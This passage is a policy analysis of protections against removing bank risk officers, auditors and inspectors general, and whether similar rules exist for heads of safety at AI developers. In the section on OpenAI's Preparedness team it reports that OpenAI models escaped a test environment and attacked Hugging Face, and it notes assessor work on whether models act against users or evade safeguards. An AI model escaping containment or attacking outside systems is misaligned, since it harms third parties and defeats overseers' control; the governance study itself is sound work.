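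Comparing a company with itself over time controls for its attitude to risk only if that attitude stays the same. A new board might cut risky lending and promote the CRO in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further statistical tests and concluded that such changes could not explain the whole result, though they considered it very difficult to separate the effect of the risk function from that of changing attitudes. Companies with stronger risk functions also tended to have more independent boards, so some of the apparent benefit of a strong CRO may come from the directors.

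The same difficulty would be worse in a study of removal protection. A cautious bank has little reason to dismiss its CRO, so the CRO would keep the job with or without a rule. If researchers found that safer banks kept their CROs longer, they would learn almost nothing about the rule's effect.

Ellul and Yerramilli found no link between the index and share returns outside the crisis years, which suggests that investors may place little value on strong risk controls until a crisis. If so, a chief executive whose pay depends on the share price has little financial reason to strengthen the CRO's position in a good year. This is a modest argument for making protection compulsory, since banks may not provide it voluntarily.

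### What happened when the law required a CRO

The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required banks above certain sizes to have a chief risk officer and a risk committee of the board, which gave researchers something closer to an experiment. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, used this change in two ways.

Researchers used two methods to test whether requiring a bank to have a chief risk officer (CRO) or a risk committee reduces its risk. First, they compared the change in risk at banks that had to comply with the change at banks that did not. If risk fell by 10 percent in the first group and 8 percent in the second, they would attribute only 2 percentage points of the fall to the law. Second, they compared banks just above a size threshold with banks just below it. If the threshold were $50 billion, for instance,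 a bank with $51 billion in assets would differ little from one with $49 billion, apart from the legal requirement. The researchers found that neither a CRO nor a risk committee had any causal effect on a bank's risk.

This is compatible with the results from the crisis, because Ellul and Yerramilli studied how strong the risk function was, while the Cleveland paper studied the effect of having a CRO or a committee at all. A bank that appoints a CRO only because the law requires one can withhold the authority that would make the appointment useful. Ellul and Yerramilli had considered the possibility that banks might appoint risk managers "merely to satisfy bank supervisors" while traders and executives kept the real power.

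Supporters and critics of removal protection can both use the Cleveland result. Supporters can point out that the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY lets large bank holding companies remove a CRO without anyone's approval, so many of the CROs in question may have had no effect because the chief executive could dismiss them at will. (Some did have protection, because their companies owned national banks that the OCC's guidelines covered from 2014.) Critics can reply that a removal rule is another formal requirement, and that a bank able to meet the requirement to have a CRO only on paper can do the same with a removal rule. This reply is stronger against a required board vote than against regular private meetings with a supervisor, because a friendly board can easily approve a removal, while a supervisor will notice if the CRO has nothing to say.

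Figures on turnover are less informative, because promotions, better offers and dismissals would all shorten average tenure. At the 50 largest US bank holding companies, the average tenure of a CRO fell from 4.1 years in 2017 to 3.54 years in 2018, according to an analysis by the search firm Second Line Advisors, reported in American Banker's *Banks seek new blood to fill evolving CRO role*. The newspaper suggested that the growing demands of the job might explain the trend. A more useful study would count only departures within a year of a recorded dispute, which would require access to the supervisors' files.

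### How few countries had removal rules in 2013

The crisis results also come from a time when removal rules hardly existed. In February 2013, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation among the G20 economies, published its *Thematic Review on Risk Governance*. The review asked regulators in 24 jurisdictions whether the board's risk committee had to have a key role in appointing and dismissing the CRO.

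| Position in the 2013 review | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 19, including France, Germany, India, the UK and the US |
| Risk committee has a role | China and Singapore |
| Board decides | Turkey |
| Committee may only recommend | Indonesia |
| Requirement planned | Canada |

The table may slightly understate protection. The question was about the risk committee, so a country that required approval by the full board could have answered no, although Turkey reported its full-board rule anyway. Still, the Basel Committee had recommended board approval since October 2010, and more than two years later few of its members had acted on this.

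The rule spread much faster through binding law. Six of the 19 jurisdictions without a requirement (France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the UK) belonged to the EU, whose directive obliged them to adopt one later in 2013. The OCC issued its guidelines in 2014, and India followed in 2017. At least eight of the 19 have therefore adopted some form of board approval since the review.

Heads of internal audit were not much better protected than chief risk officers. Singapore, Hong Kong and Indonesia required the audit committee to approve the dismissal of a head of audit, and Indonesian banks also had to report it to the supervisor. Hong Kong had no such approval requirement for chief risk officers.

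The Financial Stability Board also surveyed 36 large banks and broker-dealers, but did not publish how many needed a board vote to remove a CRO. Almost all reported having a CRO with firm-wide responsibility. Only a few said the chair of the risk committee helped assess the CRO's performance. At the rest, the chief executive could presumably write the poor appraisals later used to justify a dismissal. National supervisors judged that 53 percent of the firms met all the review's criteria for the risk management function, but only 36 percent of the firms in emerging and developing economies did.

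Countries adopted the rule in different years, so researchers could in principle compare early adopters with late ones. They would have to account for all the other differences between, say, Singapore in 2013 and India in 2017, and the problem of hidden removals would remain.

### Pressure on heads of internal audit

Surveys of auditors show how often executives try to influence the people who check on them. Larry Rittenberg of the University of Wisconsin and Patricia Miller of Deloitte carried out the best-known one for the Institute of Internal Auditors' research foundation. They surveyed 494 heads of internal audit in North America and interviewed others, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

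*Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2015) reports that nearly 55 percent of respondents, or about 270 people, had at least once been told to omit or change an important finding, and about 49 percent had been told to stay out of a high-risk area. Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* adds that 31.5 percent had been told to work in a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone else.

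The survey figures do not show how many of these auditors refused, or what happened to those who did. In a presentation of the research, Miller listed what appear to be the consequences but did not say how common each was. Some heads of audit lost their jobs in a restructuring, some negotiated a package to leave, and some were eventually dismissed. Others stayed, but executives stopped speaking to them, restricted their access to information or refused them more staff.

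A rule that covers only formal dismissals would miss most of that list. Of the rules described earlier, Luxembourg's duty to report every kind of departure and Bahrain's former rule on "other changes" to the CRO's position come closest to covering what happened to these auditors.

Miller also described how executives got their way without removing anyone. One swayed the outcome by giving the chief executive and the board a version of events before the head of audit could present the results. After one head of audit ignored an executive and reported an issue to the board, the invitations to important executive meetings stopped. In another case, the chief executive refused, on a lawyer's advice, to meet the head of audit, to avoid direct knowledge of the problem. At a large government agency, by contrast, the board's support was critical to completing an audit that had grown from a review of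 profit sharing into a fraud investigation. Miller listed a weak audit committee among the factors that make pressure worse.

In a later survey of more than 14,500 audit professionals in 166 countries, a lower share, 23 percent, said they had been directed to suppress or significantly modify a finding they believed to be valid, according to CFO magazine. Another 11 percent preferred not to answer. Rittenberg, who wrote the report, added the two groups to get a "pressure score" of 34 percent. This score is best read as an upper limit, since some people decline to answer any sensitive question. The difference from the American survey is not surprising, because the global survey was open to auditors of every rank, and an executive who wants a finding removed is more likely to approach the head of the department than a junior employee.

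Pressure also takes milder forms. In Accountants Daily's *Internal auditors ‘bullied into silence’*, an Australian auditor described senior managers who wanted fewer audits each year because they did not want a longer list of unresolved problems. Another reported that an executive pushed for changes to a report after the final version had come out.

These surveys show that the problem is common, which is a reason to want protection, but they don't show that protection works. None of the published figures compares auditors whose dismissal needs a committee's approval with those whose dismissal does not. Auditors who had experienced the problem may also have been more likely to respond. The American question covered a whole career, so one bad instruction in 20 years counts the same as one every month. A future survey could easily fix the main gap by asking each head of audit who must approve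 their removal, then comparing how often the problem occurs with and without committee approval.

### Inspectors general and the 30-day notice

US inspectors general audit federal agencies from within, and the president appoints many of them with the Senate's consent. They provide a test of one protection, the requirement to give notice of a removal, with reasons.

During his first term, Donald Trump dismissed several inspectors general and gave no reason beyond a "loss of confidence". Congress responded by amending the law in 2022, according to the news site Law & Crime. A president must now give Congress 30 days' notice before a removal takes effect, together with a "substantive rationale" that includes detailed and case-specific reasons. Congress was trying to solve a problem that bank supervisors also face when they receive a stock phrase instead of an explanation.

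On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. The White House personnel office told them in a two-sentence e-mail that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Congress received neither the 30 days' notice nor the case-specific reasons that the law requires.

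Eight of the 17 sued in February. The government's lawyers argued that the president could remove inspectors general without showing cause or waiting 30 days, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. While the case was pending, the president nominated successors at four of the eight agencies.

On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that it was "obvious" the president had broken the law in firing the inspectors general, but she refused to reinstate them (Government Executive, *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*, 2025). To win an injunction, they had to show irreparable harm, and she wrote that their "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*,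 2025). If she had reinstated them, the president could have sent Congress a proper notice and removed them again 30 days later.

The judge left open whether the inspectors general were entitled to other remedies, such as back pay, until the Supreme Court had decided a related case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, which it did on 29 June 2026. The Court held by six votes to three that Congress may not limit the president to removing members of the Federal Trade Commission "for cause", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The decision does not by itself settle the inspectors general's case, because they have a right to notice but no list of permitted grounds for removal. In July 2026 both sides were preparing to ask for judgment without a trial, and no final ruling appears to have followed.

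*Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that the president had dismissed nearly 20 inspectors general by June 2026. The administration had also withheld money from the council that coordinates their work, but restored it in November 2025, according to the political news service Legis1. Two months after Newhouse's article, *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) described cancelled reports, deleted web pages and less oversight of the government.

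The decline is not complete. Goldsmith (2026), in *Inspectors General Live!*, agrees that inspectors general are weaker as a group, but describes a September 2026 report on the Iran war by three inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, whom Trump had appointed. The report contained information that the administration had withheld and that contradicted its public account. An inspector general whose predecessor lost the job overnight can therefore still publish unwelcome findings, although one report does not show how many others were never written.

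### What carries over to companies

The remedy is about as weak for CROs. A court will value a right to 30 days' notice at about 30 days' pay. If a bank dismissed its CRO without telling the supervisor, the CRO could hardly claim more than the pay for the missing period, so the threat that makes a bank comply has to come from the supervisor.

A bank is easier to control than a president in that respect, because a supervisor can fine it or revoke its licence. Congress can hold hearings or refuse to confirm a successor, but it cannot fine the president, and in January 2025 the president's own party controlled both chambers. In the decision model, the removal of the inspectors general therefore counts as notice with a penalty close to zero, where the model predicts no deterrence. The case is weak evidence that notice fails when the supervisor has real powers, but stronger evidence that it fails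 when the supervisor already agrees with the chief executive, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did about its CRO.

The government's constitutional argument rests on the president's authority over the executive branch, so it doesn't apply to banks, whose chief executives have no comparable claim. A legislature may restrict the dismissal of a chief risk officer as it restricts the dismissal of other employees.

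The requirement for case-specific reasons does seem useful in a company. The judge readily found a breach because "changing priorities", sent to 17 people at once, was plainly not a detailed reason to remove any one of them. The same two words might have satisfied a rule that asked only for "the reason". A bank that removed its CRO and its heads of compliance and audit in one reorganisation would have similar difficulty justifying each removal in Luxembourg, which demands a detailed justification, but not under a rule that accepts a single line.

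The effect of publicity is harder to compare. The dismissals became national news at once, but the president did not reverse them. Voters could respond only at the next election, whereas a bank's large depositors can move their money the same day. A chief executive therefore has more to fear from publicity than a president does, but for the same reason a bank will try harder to keep a removal quiet.

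On the day of the *Slaughter* decision, the Supreme Court also ruled on the president's attempt to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor for cause. It held that the administration had failed to let her argue her case, according to Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. A court could still usefully enforce her right to a hearing because a hearing might change the decision, whereas 30 more days in office would only have postponed the inspectors general's departure. The bank rules on board approval give the CRO no such hearing. Adding one would take perhaps an hour of the directors' time, and a supervisor could enforce it by telling the bank not to remove the CRO until the directors have heard her.

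## What protects heads of safety and risk at AI developers now

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also employ people to report unwelcome risks. Their titles include head of safety, head of preparedness and Responsible Scaling Officer, and any of them may have to tell the chief executive that a profitable model is too dangerous to release. No AI law in force in late 2026 appears to restrict their removal, and no leading developer seems to have published a rule that does. The laws protect employees who report certain dangers, but not a head of safety who has made no such report.

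Developers also have no supervisor like a bank's. The closest is the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. American state attorneys general can investigate and sue, but they do not meet with a developer's head of safety every quarter.

| Law or policy | Who may remove the head of safety | Who must be told | Private contact with an authority | Fixed term |
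|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No rule | AI Office, if the company reallocates responsibilities | Protected from retaliation | None |
| California, SB 53 | No rule | Nobody | Protected from retaliation | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No rule | Nobody | No right specific to the post | None |
| Anthropic | No published limit | No published duty | No published right | None published |
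| OpenAI | No published limit | No published duty | No published right | None published |
| Google DeepMind | No published limit | No published duty | No published right | None published |

The company rows describe published policies. A developer may have stronger rules in a board charter or an employment contract, but outsiders cannot check whether it follows them.

### The EU Code of Practice

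The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Developers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for developers' staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance another way. The Commission's enforcement powers start in August 2026.

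Much of Measure 8.1 of the Code comes from banking. A company can satisfy it by having a board committee oversee risk and by making an executive, for example a chief risk officer, responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management. That executive must not also run core business activities such as research and product development. The measure also mentions a chief audit executive as someone who could check the arrangements.

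The Code copies the risk posts that banks have, but not the rule on removing the people who hold them. A signatory must describe in its safety framework how it divides responsibility for risk, and must give the AI Office updated versions. The Office should therefore find out if a company abolishes the post of chief risk officer (CRO), but not necessarily if the company replaces one CRO with another.

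Other parts of the Code deal with disguised removal. Under Measures 8.2 and 8.3, signatories must give risk management teams appropriate resources, keep them independent and reward them for estimating risk correctly. A company that halved its head of safety's staff, or tied her bonus to release dates, could breach the Code even if she kept her title. "Appropriate" is as hard to define as "sufficient" is in the EU's banking directive.

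Signatories also promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives a competent authority information about systemic risk that they reasonably believe to be true. The promise covers dismissal, demotion, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has given employees enforceable rights against such retaliation, but only if their contracts come under EU law. Many of the leading developers' safety staff work in California or London, where the directive does not apply.

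### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. The law specifically protects employees who assess or manage catastrophic risk, which plainly includes a head of safety. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe, they may report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with power to investigate. The developer may not punish them for reporting or forbid such reports by contract.

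SB 53 protects internal warnings, so it is in one respect broader than the American banking statute, which protects a bank officer only if the information reaches the government. The larger developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Anonymity does little to protect a head of safety, because so few other people would know what she knows.

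SB 53 could also protect the post, if a developer chose to use it that way. Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each failure to follow that framework. A developer could state in its framework that only its independent directors may remove the head of safety, and removing the head any other way would then break the law. But $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, and the developer could amend the framework before the removal, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

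New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Neither law treats the removal of a head of safety as an incident. New York plans to have its Department of Financial Services oversee developers. The department also supervises banks, so its officials will be familiar with the idea of asking why a risk officer left.

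No later federal statute seems to have filled the gap. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. An individual officer cannot enforce a pledge of that kind. Drawing on experience helping AI whistleblowers, Koch argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that such self-policing is dangerous.

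### Why protecting a report doesn't protect the post

Suppose a head of safety finds that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and tells the chief executive not to release it. The company dismisses her a week later. Under SB 53 her warning counts as a protected disclosure, because the chief executive has authority over her. Once she shows that it contributed to the dismissal, the burden of proof shifts to the company, as it does under the American banking statute. This favors her, although the case may take years.

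Now suppose the company gave her team four days for tests that need three weeks, and she tells the chief executive that nobody can know whether the model is safe. She may well be right, and much of a risk officer's work consists of objections like this. But because her complaint is that evidence is missing, a court could find that she had no reasonable cause to believe in a specific danger.

An AI company might also move its head of safety's testers into the product group and give her a new title as an adviser. She could call this retaliation, but she would first have to identify a protected report and connect it to the reorganisation. At a bank under the EU rules, the directors would have to vote before she lost the post, whatever she had or hadn't reported. That protection is triggered by an event everyone can see, whereas a whistleblower claim requires a court to work out the company's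 motive.

### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle catastrophic risk. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a history by the AI governance research institute GovAI, lists the commitment to appoint the officer among those that lasted from the 2023 version through version 2.2. Under version 2.0, the officer approved training and deployment decisions, received reports that staff had broken the policy, and had to notify the board of serious breaches.

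When Anthropic published that version in October 2024, it gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A bank supervisor would object to one person holding both roles, because a CRO should have no responsibility for the business whose risks she checks. But a co-founder with a large shareholding is difficult to push out, even without a rule against it. A hired successor would not have that protection.

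Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in force, took effect on 8 July 2026. Recent changes have strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors to Anthropic's board and whose members are meant to be financially disinterested. Since April, Anthropic has had to brief the Trust regularly, and the Trust can request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. A trustee could use a briefing to ask why a safety officer had left, but only if the trustee knew about the departure and thought to ask.

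The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so the company is mostly asking outsiders to trust it. He does give weight to the vetoes that executives, the board and the Trust hold over a major advance in capabilities. Several people would have to let such an advance go ahead, so removing one officer would achieve less.

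### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's strongest safeguard is the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's corporate restructuring in return for commitments from the company. Under these commitments, the committee can require safety measures and halt a model's release, and its chair may not sit on the company's own board.

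These commitments protect the committee from the company's management but do not appear to protect the executive who runs safety day to day. The committee therefore resembles a bank's risk committee with an unusually strong veto and no say over who is CRO. It still needs somebody inside the company to tell it what is wrong, so if the head of safety leaves quietly, it will have worse information when deciding whether to use its veto.

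The directors' independence is also in dispute. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment by campaigners a year after the restructuring, counts 11 directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's. The agreement with California required a second director who served only the Foundation. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. If the Foundation's board voted on removing a head of safety, the nine directors who sit on both boards could supply all six votes needed for a majority.

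The same campaigners say the agreement obliges the Foundation to give the committee adequate staff and resources. In November 2025, a coalition called Not For Private Gain had already questioned whether a handful of part-time directors could do the work. Bank risk committees have the same problem, which is one reason banks employ a CRO.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind divides responsibility among councils. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, internal governance bodies, such as an AGI Safety Council, review the company's plans when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found some form of accountability in all 12 developers' policies that it compared, including Google DeepMind's. It defines accountability as an intention to set up oversight of whether the company follows its policy,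 which doesn't require protecting anyone's job.

One advantage of a council over a single officer is that a chief executive would have to replace several members to change its position. But if executives choose the members and can reassign them without telling anyone, outsiders may never notice the reassignments. Google DeepMind is also one part of a very large group, so the parent company's directors could easily be unaware of a change in its safety management.

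### Resignations

Safety leaders who resigned from AI developers have often spoken more openly about their departures than CROs have. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they had led the Superalignment team's work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for more powerful AI, resigned that October and published a long explanation. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, released his resignation letter.

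The public learned of these departures within days, whereas Silicon Valley Bank disclosed its CRO's exit after ten months. The news came out quickly because the researchers had large followings, could find other work and, in some cases, were willing to criticise a former employer, not because a rule required disclosure. A head of safety with a mortgage and a pending share sale may prefer to say nothing. Public letters also give only one side, and no authority had a duty to compare them with the company's files.

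### Reorganisations

The case that most resembles a change of chief risk officer came in July 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems for two years, was leaving after a restructuring that merged the safety and research teams. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent successor.

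None of this shows that OpenAI pushed Heidecke out. In a similar case at a bank under Luxembourg's notice rules, the supervisor would have had documents to check whether the departure was forced. The new reporting line also fits poorly with Measure 8.1 of the EU Code, under which the executive who monitors risk would not also run research. OpenAI could comply by giving the risk-monitoring role to someone other than Glaese.

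Weeks later, a dispute began over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, shortly after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI replied that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, noted that in both accounts the work was divided by subject, and that nobody seemed to have lost their job.

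They disagree about the word "disbanded". For removal protection, it matters more whether one senior person still has distinct responsibility for the whole assessment, as the EU's banking directive would require. OpenAI points to Jain, who is also responsible for much else. A bank that split up its risk department this way would at least have to explain the change to an examiner.

### Dismissals

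OpenAI has openly dismissed safety researchers, though none described here was its head of safety. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He later said the leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment, and that the company had also complained about a security memo he had sent to the board. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal.

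A similar dispute began in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally, not in writing, that he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's e-mail. She said the company had given her access to it for recruiting, and that she had asked for the access to end.

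OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on handling information. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face, and it denied dismissing the three employees for raising safety concerns. It has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The three were too junior for rules on post holders to have covered them, but an authority entitled to detailed reasons could have compared OpenAI's account with theirs.

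According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the researchers sent an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others. They could reach the committee only after losing their jobs. Their case also exposes a gap in SB 53. Its list of protected recipients includes public authorities, superiors and colleagues but not private evaluators, so an employee who briefs METR has no specific protection under that list for what she tells it.

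### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, the news site Vox reported that month. A long-serving employee's shares could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who declined to sign, said he had expected to give up most of his family's wealth.

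Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Within a week the company told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and released them from the promise not to criticise it unless the promise was mutual. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that earlier agreements had also required staff to give up whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities.

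OpenAI withdrew its terms against criticising the company because of publicity. The terms had applied to departing staff for years, but no regulator had read them. A regulator with the right Luxembourg gives its bank supervisor to see termination agreements would have found the clause in the first agreement it read. SB 53 now forbids developers to use contracts to stop safety staff from making protected disclosures, but it does not rule out a clause against criticising the company in public. Anthropic promised in its October 2024 policy that no such clause would prevent staff from raising safety concerns, but it could later revise that commitment.

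### Outside assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October and compared it to the resident examiners that supervisors place in large banks. METR has six people at Anthropic, with company equipment and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire is studying how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

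The terms differ considerably, as the announcements of the companies and assessors show:

| Assessor | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Redaction of confidential material; interviews need confirmation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and records | Redaction of non-public material; nothing on internal-only models |

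If Anthropic dismissed its Responsible Scaling Officer, METR's staff would probably hear within a day, because they share offices and internal tools with the officer's colleagues. They could look at what the officer had recently objected to and ask whether the company had changed its plans. Anthropic has no stated duty to explain the departure to METR, whose role is to assess models, but METR could argue in its published assessment that losing the officer had weakened the company's safeguards.

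Anthropic may order the redaction of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and a company could plausibly treat a personnel dispute as sensitive. Still, METR's position has improved since an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review was based on the company's report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions.

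An assessor at OpenAI would find it harder to publish an account of a removal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If a head of safety told Apollo over lunch that an executive was forcing her out, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof, such as a document, before publishing this. It could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, so a careful reader might guess that something was wrong but would not learn what it was.

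A departing safety leader's account is probably best directed to the company's own directors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full findings without redactions, and that Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions directly to the committee. If the findings included the safety leader's account, directors with the power to stop a release would read it. This comes close to a CRO's private session with the risk committee, except that the assessor, rather than the safety leader, reports to the committee, and the pilot lasts six weeks.

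OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI has a reasonable case for starting small, since the assessors will see trade secrets and details that could help an attacker. It also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, one of the principles described in Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw, but after the removal of a head of safety it could mean that the public reads about the dispute when the model is already on sale.

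Assessors such as Apollo have a contract with OpenAI, not the legal right to stay in the building that a bank examiner has. In early December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot and that Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had negotiated the right to explain such limits publicly and did so, but it had no power to make OpenAI restore the access.

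## Extending the bank rules to AI developers

No law gives the head of safety at an AI developer the protection that the chief risk officer (CRO) of an EU bank has, and nobody seems to have published a proposal that would. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and developers have suggested that developers should have a CRO, a head of internal audit or a named officer in charge of safety. Some of these proposals would also protect employees who report dangers. But none of the proposals described here appears to set out in full who may remove the officer, on what notice and with what explanation.

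### Proposals that create a post without protecting it

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that developers should copy the third line of defence at banks. A head of internal audit would report to the board, independently of management, and tell the directors how far they could trust the company's own risk reports. The auditors might find that the people who build a model also test it and play down worrying results. Staff who did not trust their managers could bring complaints to the auditors. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent, and suggests adding outside checks, such as external auditors and ethics boards, rather than restricting who may dismiss the head of audit.

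In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who can call in outside specialists, because an employee can see secrets that the company would not show a contractor. The head of audit's independence again comes from reporting directly to the board and being separate from the product and safety teams.

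*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also proposes that developers appoint a CRO. Senior managers would each own particular risks and make the decisions about them. The CRO would advise and challenge those managers but not make the decisions, and internal audit would report to the board's audit committee. Without a CRO, Campos and colleagues expect deadlines to take priority over safety. The same deadlines give executives a reason to remove a CRO, but the governance part of the framework has no rule on dismissal.

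Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI law should focus on the companies that build the most powerful models, not on individual models or their uses. Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, compares developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. They list a compulsory chief risk officer who reports directly to the board as one of several options, without endorsing it. They also point out that a developer might secretly abolish an internal safeguard, and that a law concerned only with models would not cover this. Quietly sidelining the head of safety would be a smaller change of the same kind.

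Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* (2025) would require each large developer to write a plan for managing catastrophic risk and name a "primarily responsible corporate officer" for it. The attorney general could seek penalties for material violations, but the developer would have 30 days to correct them. A company could therefore leave the officer's post empty for four weeks, release a model in that time, and then fill the post without penalty.

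In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed stronger enforcement. Developers would certify every year that they had followed their safety framework, penalties would grow with global revenue, and a government agency might be able to stop a developer from deploying further models. Developers would also have to identify the officer accountable for the framework. The proposal forbids retaliation against people who report concerns in good faith but doesn't restrict the officer's removal.

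*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), comes closest to recreating bank supervision. Under the proposal, each developer would name an officer responsible for its safety framework. A standing government team, like those the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest banks, would examine the developer's safety practices. Developers would have to report some changes within four business days, but only changes in how far AI automates their own research, so the officer's departure would not trigger a report.

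OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would have an outside auditor check each large developer's governance structures once a year, so the auditor might not learn that a head of safety had left until nearly a year later. The paper does not ask developers to name an officer.

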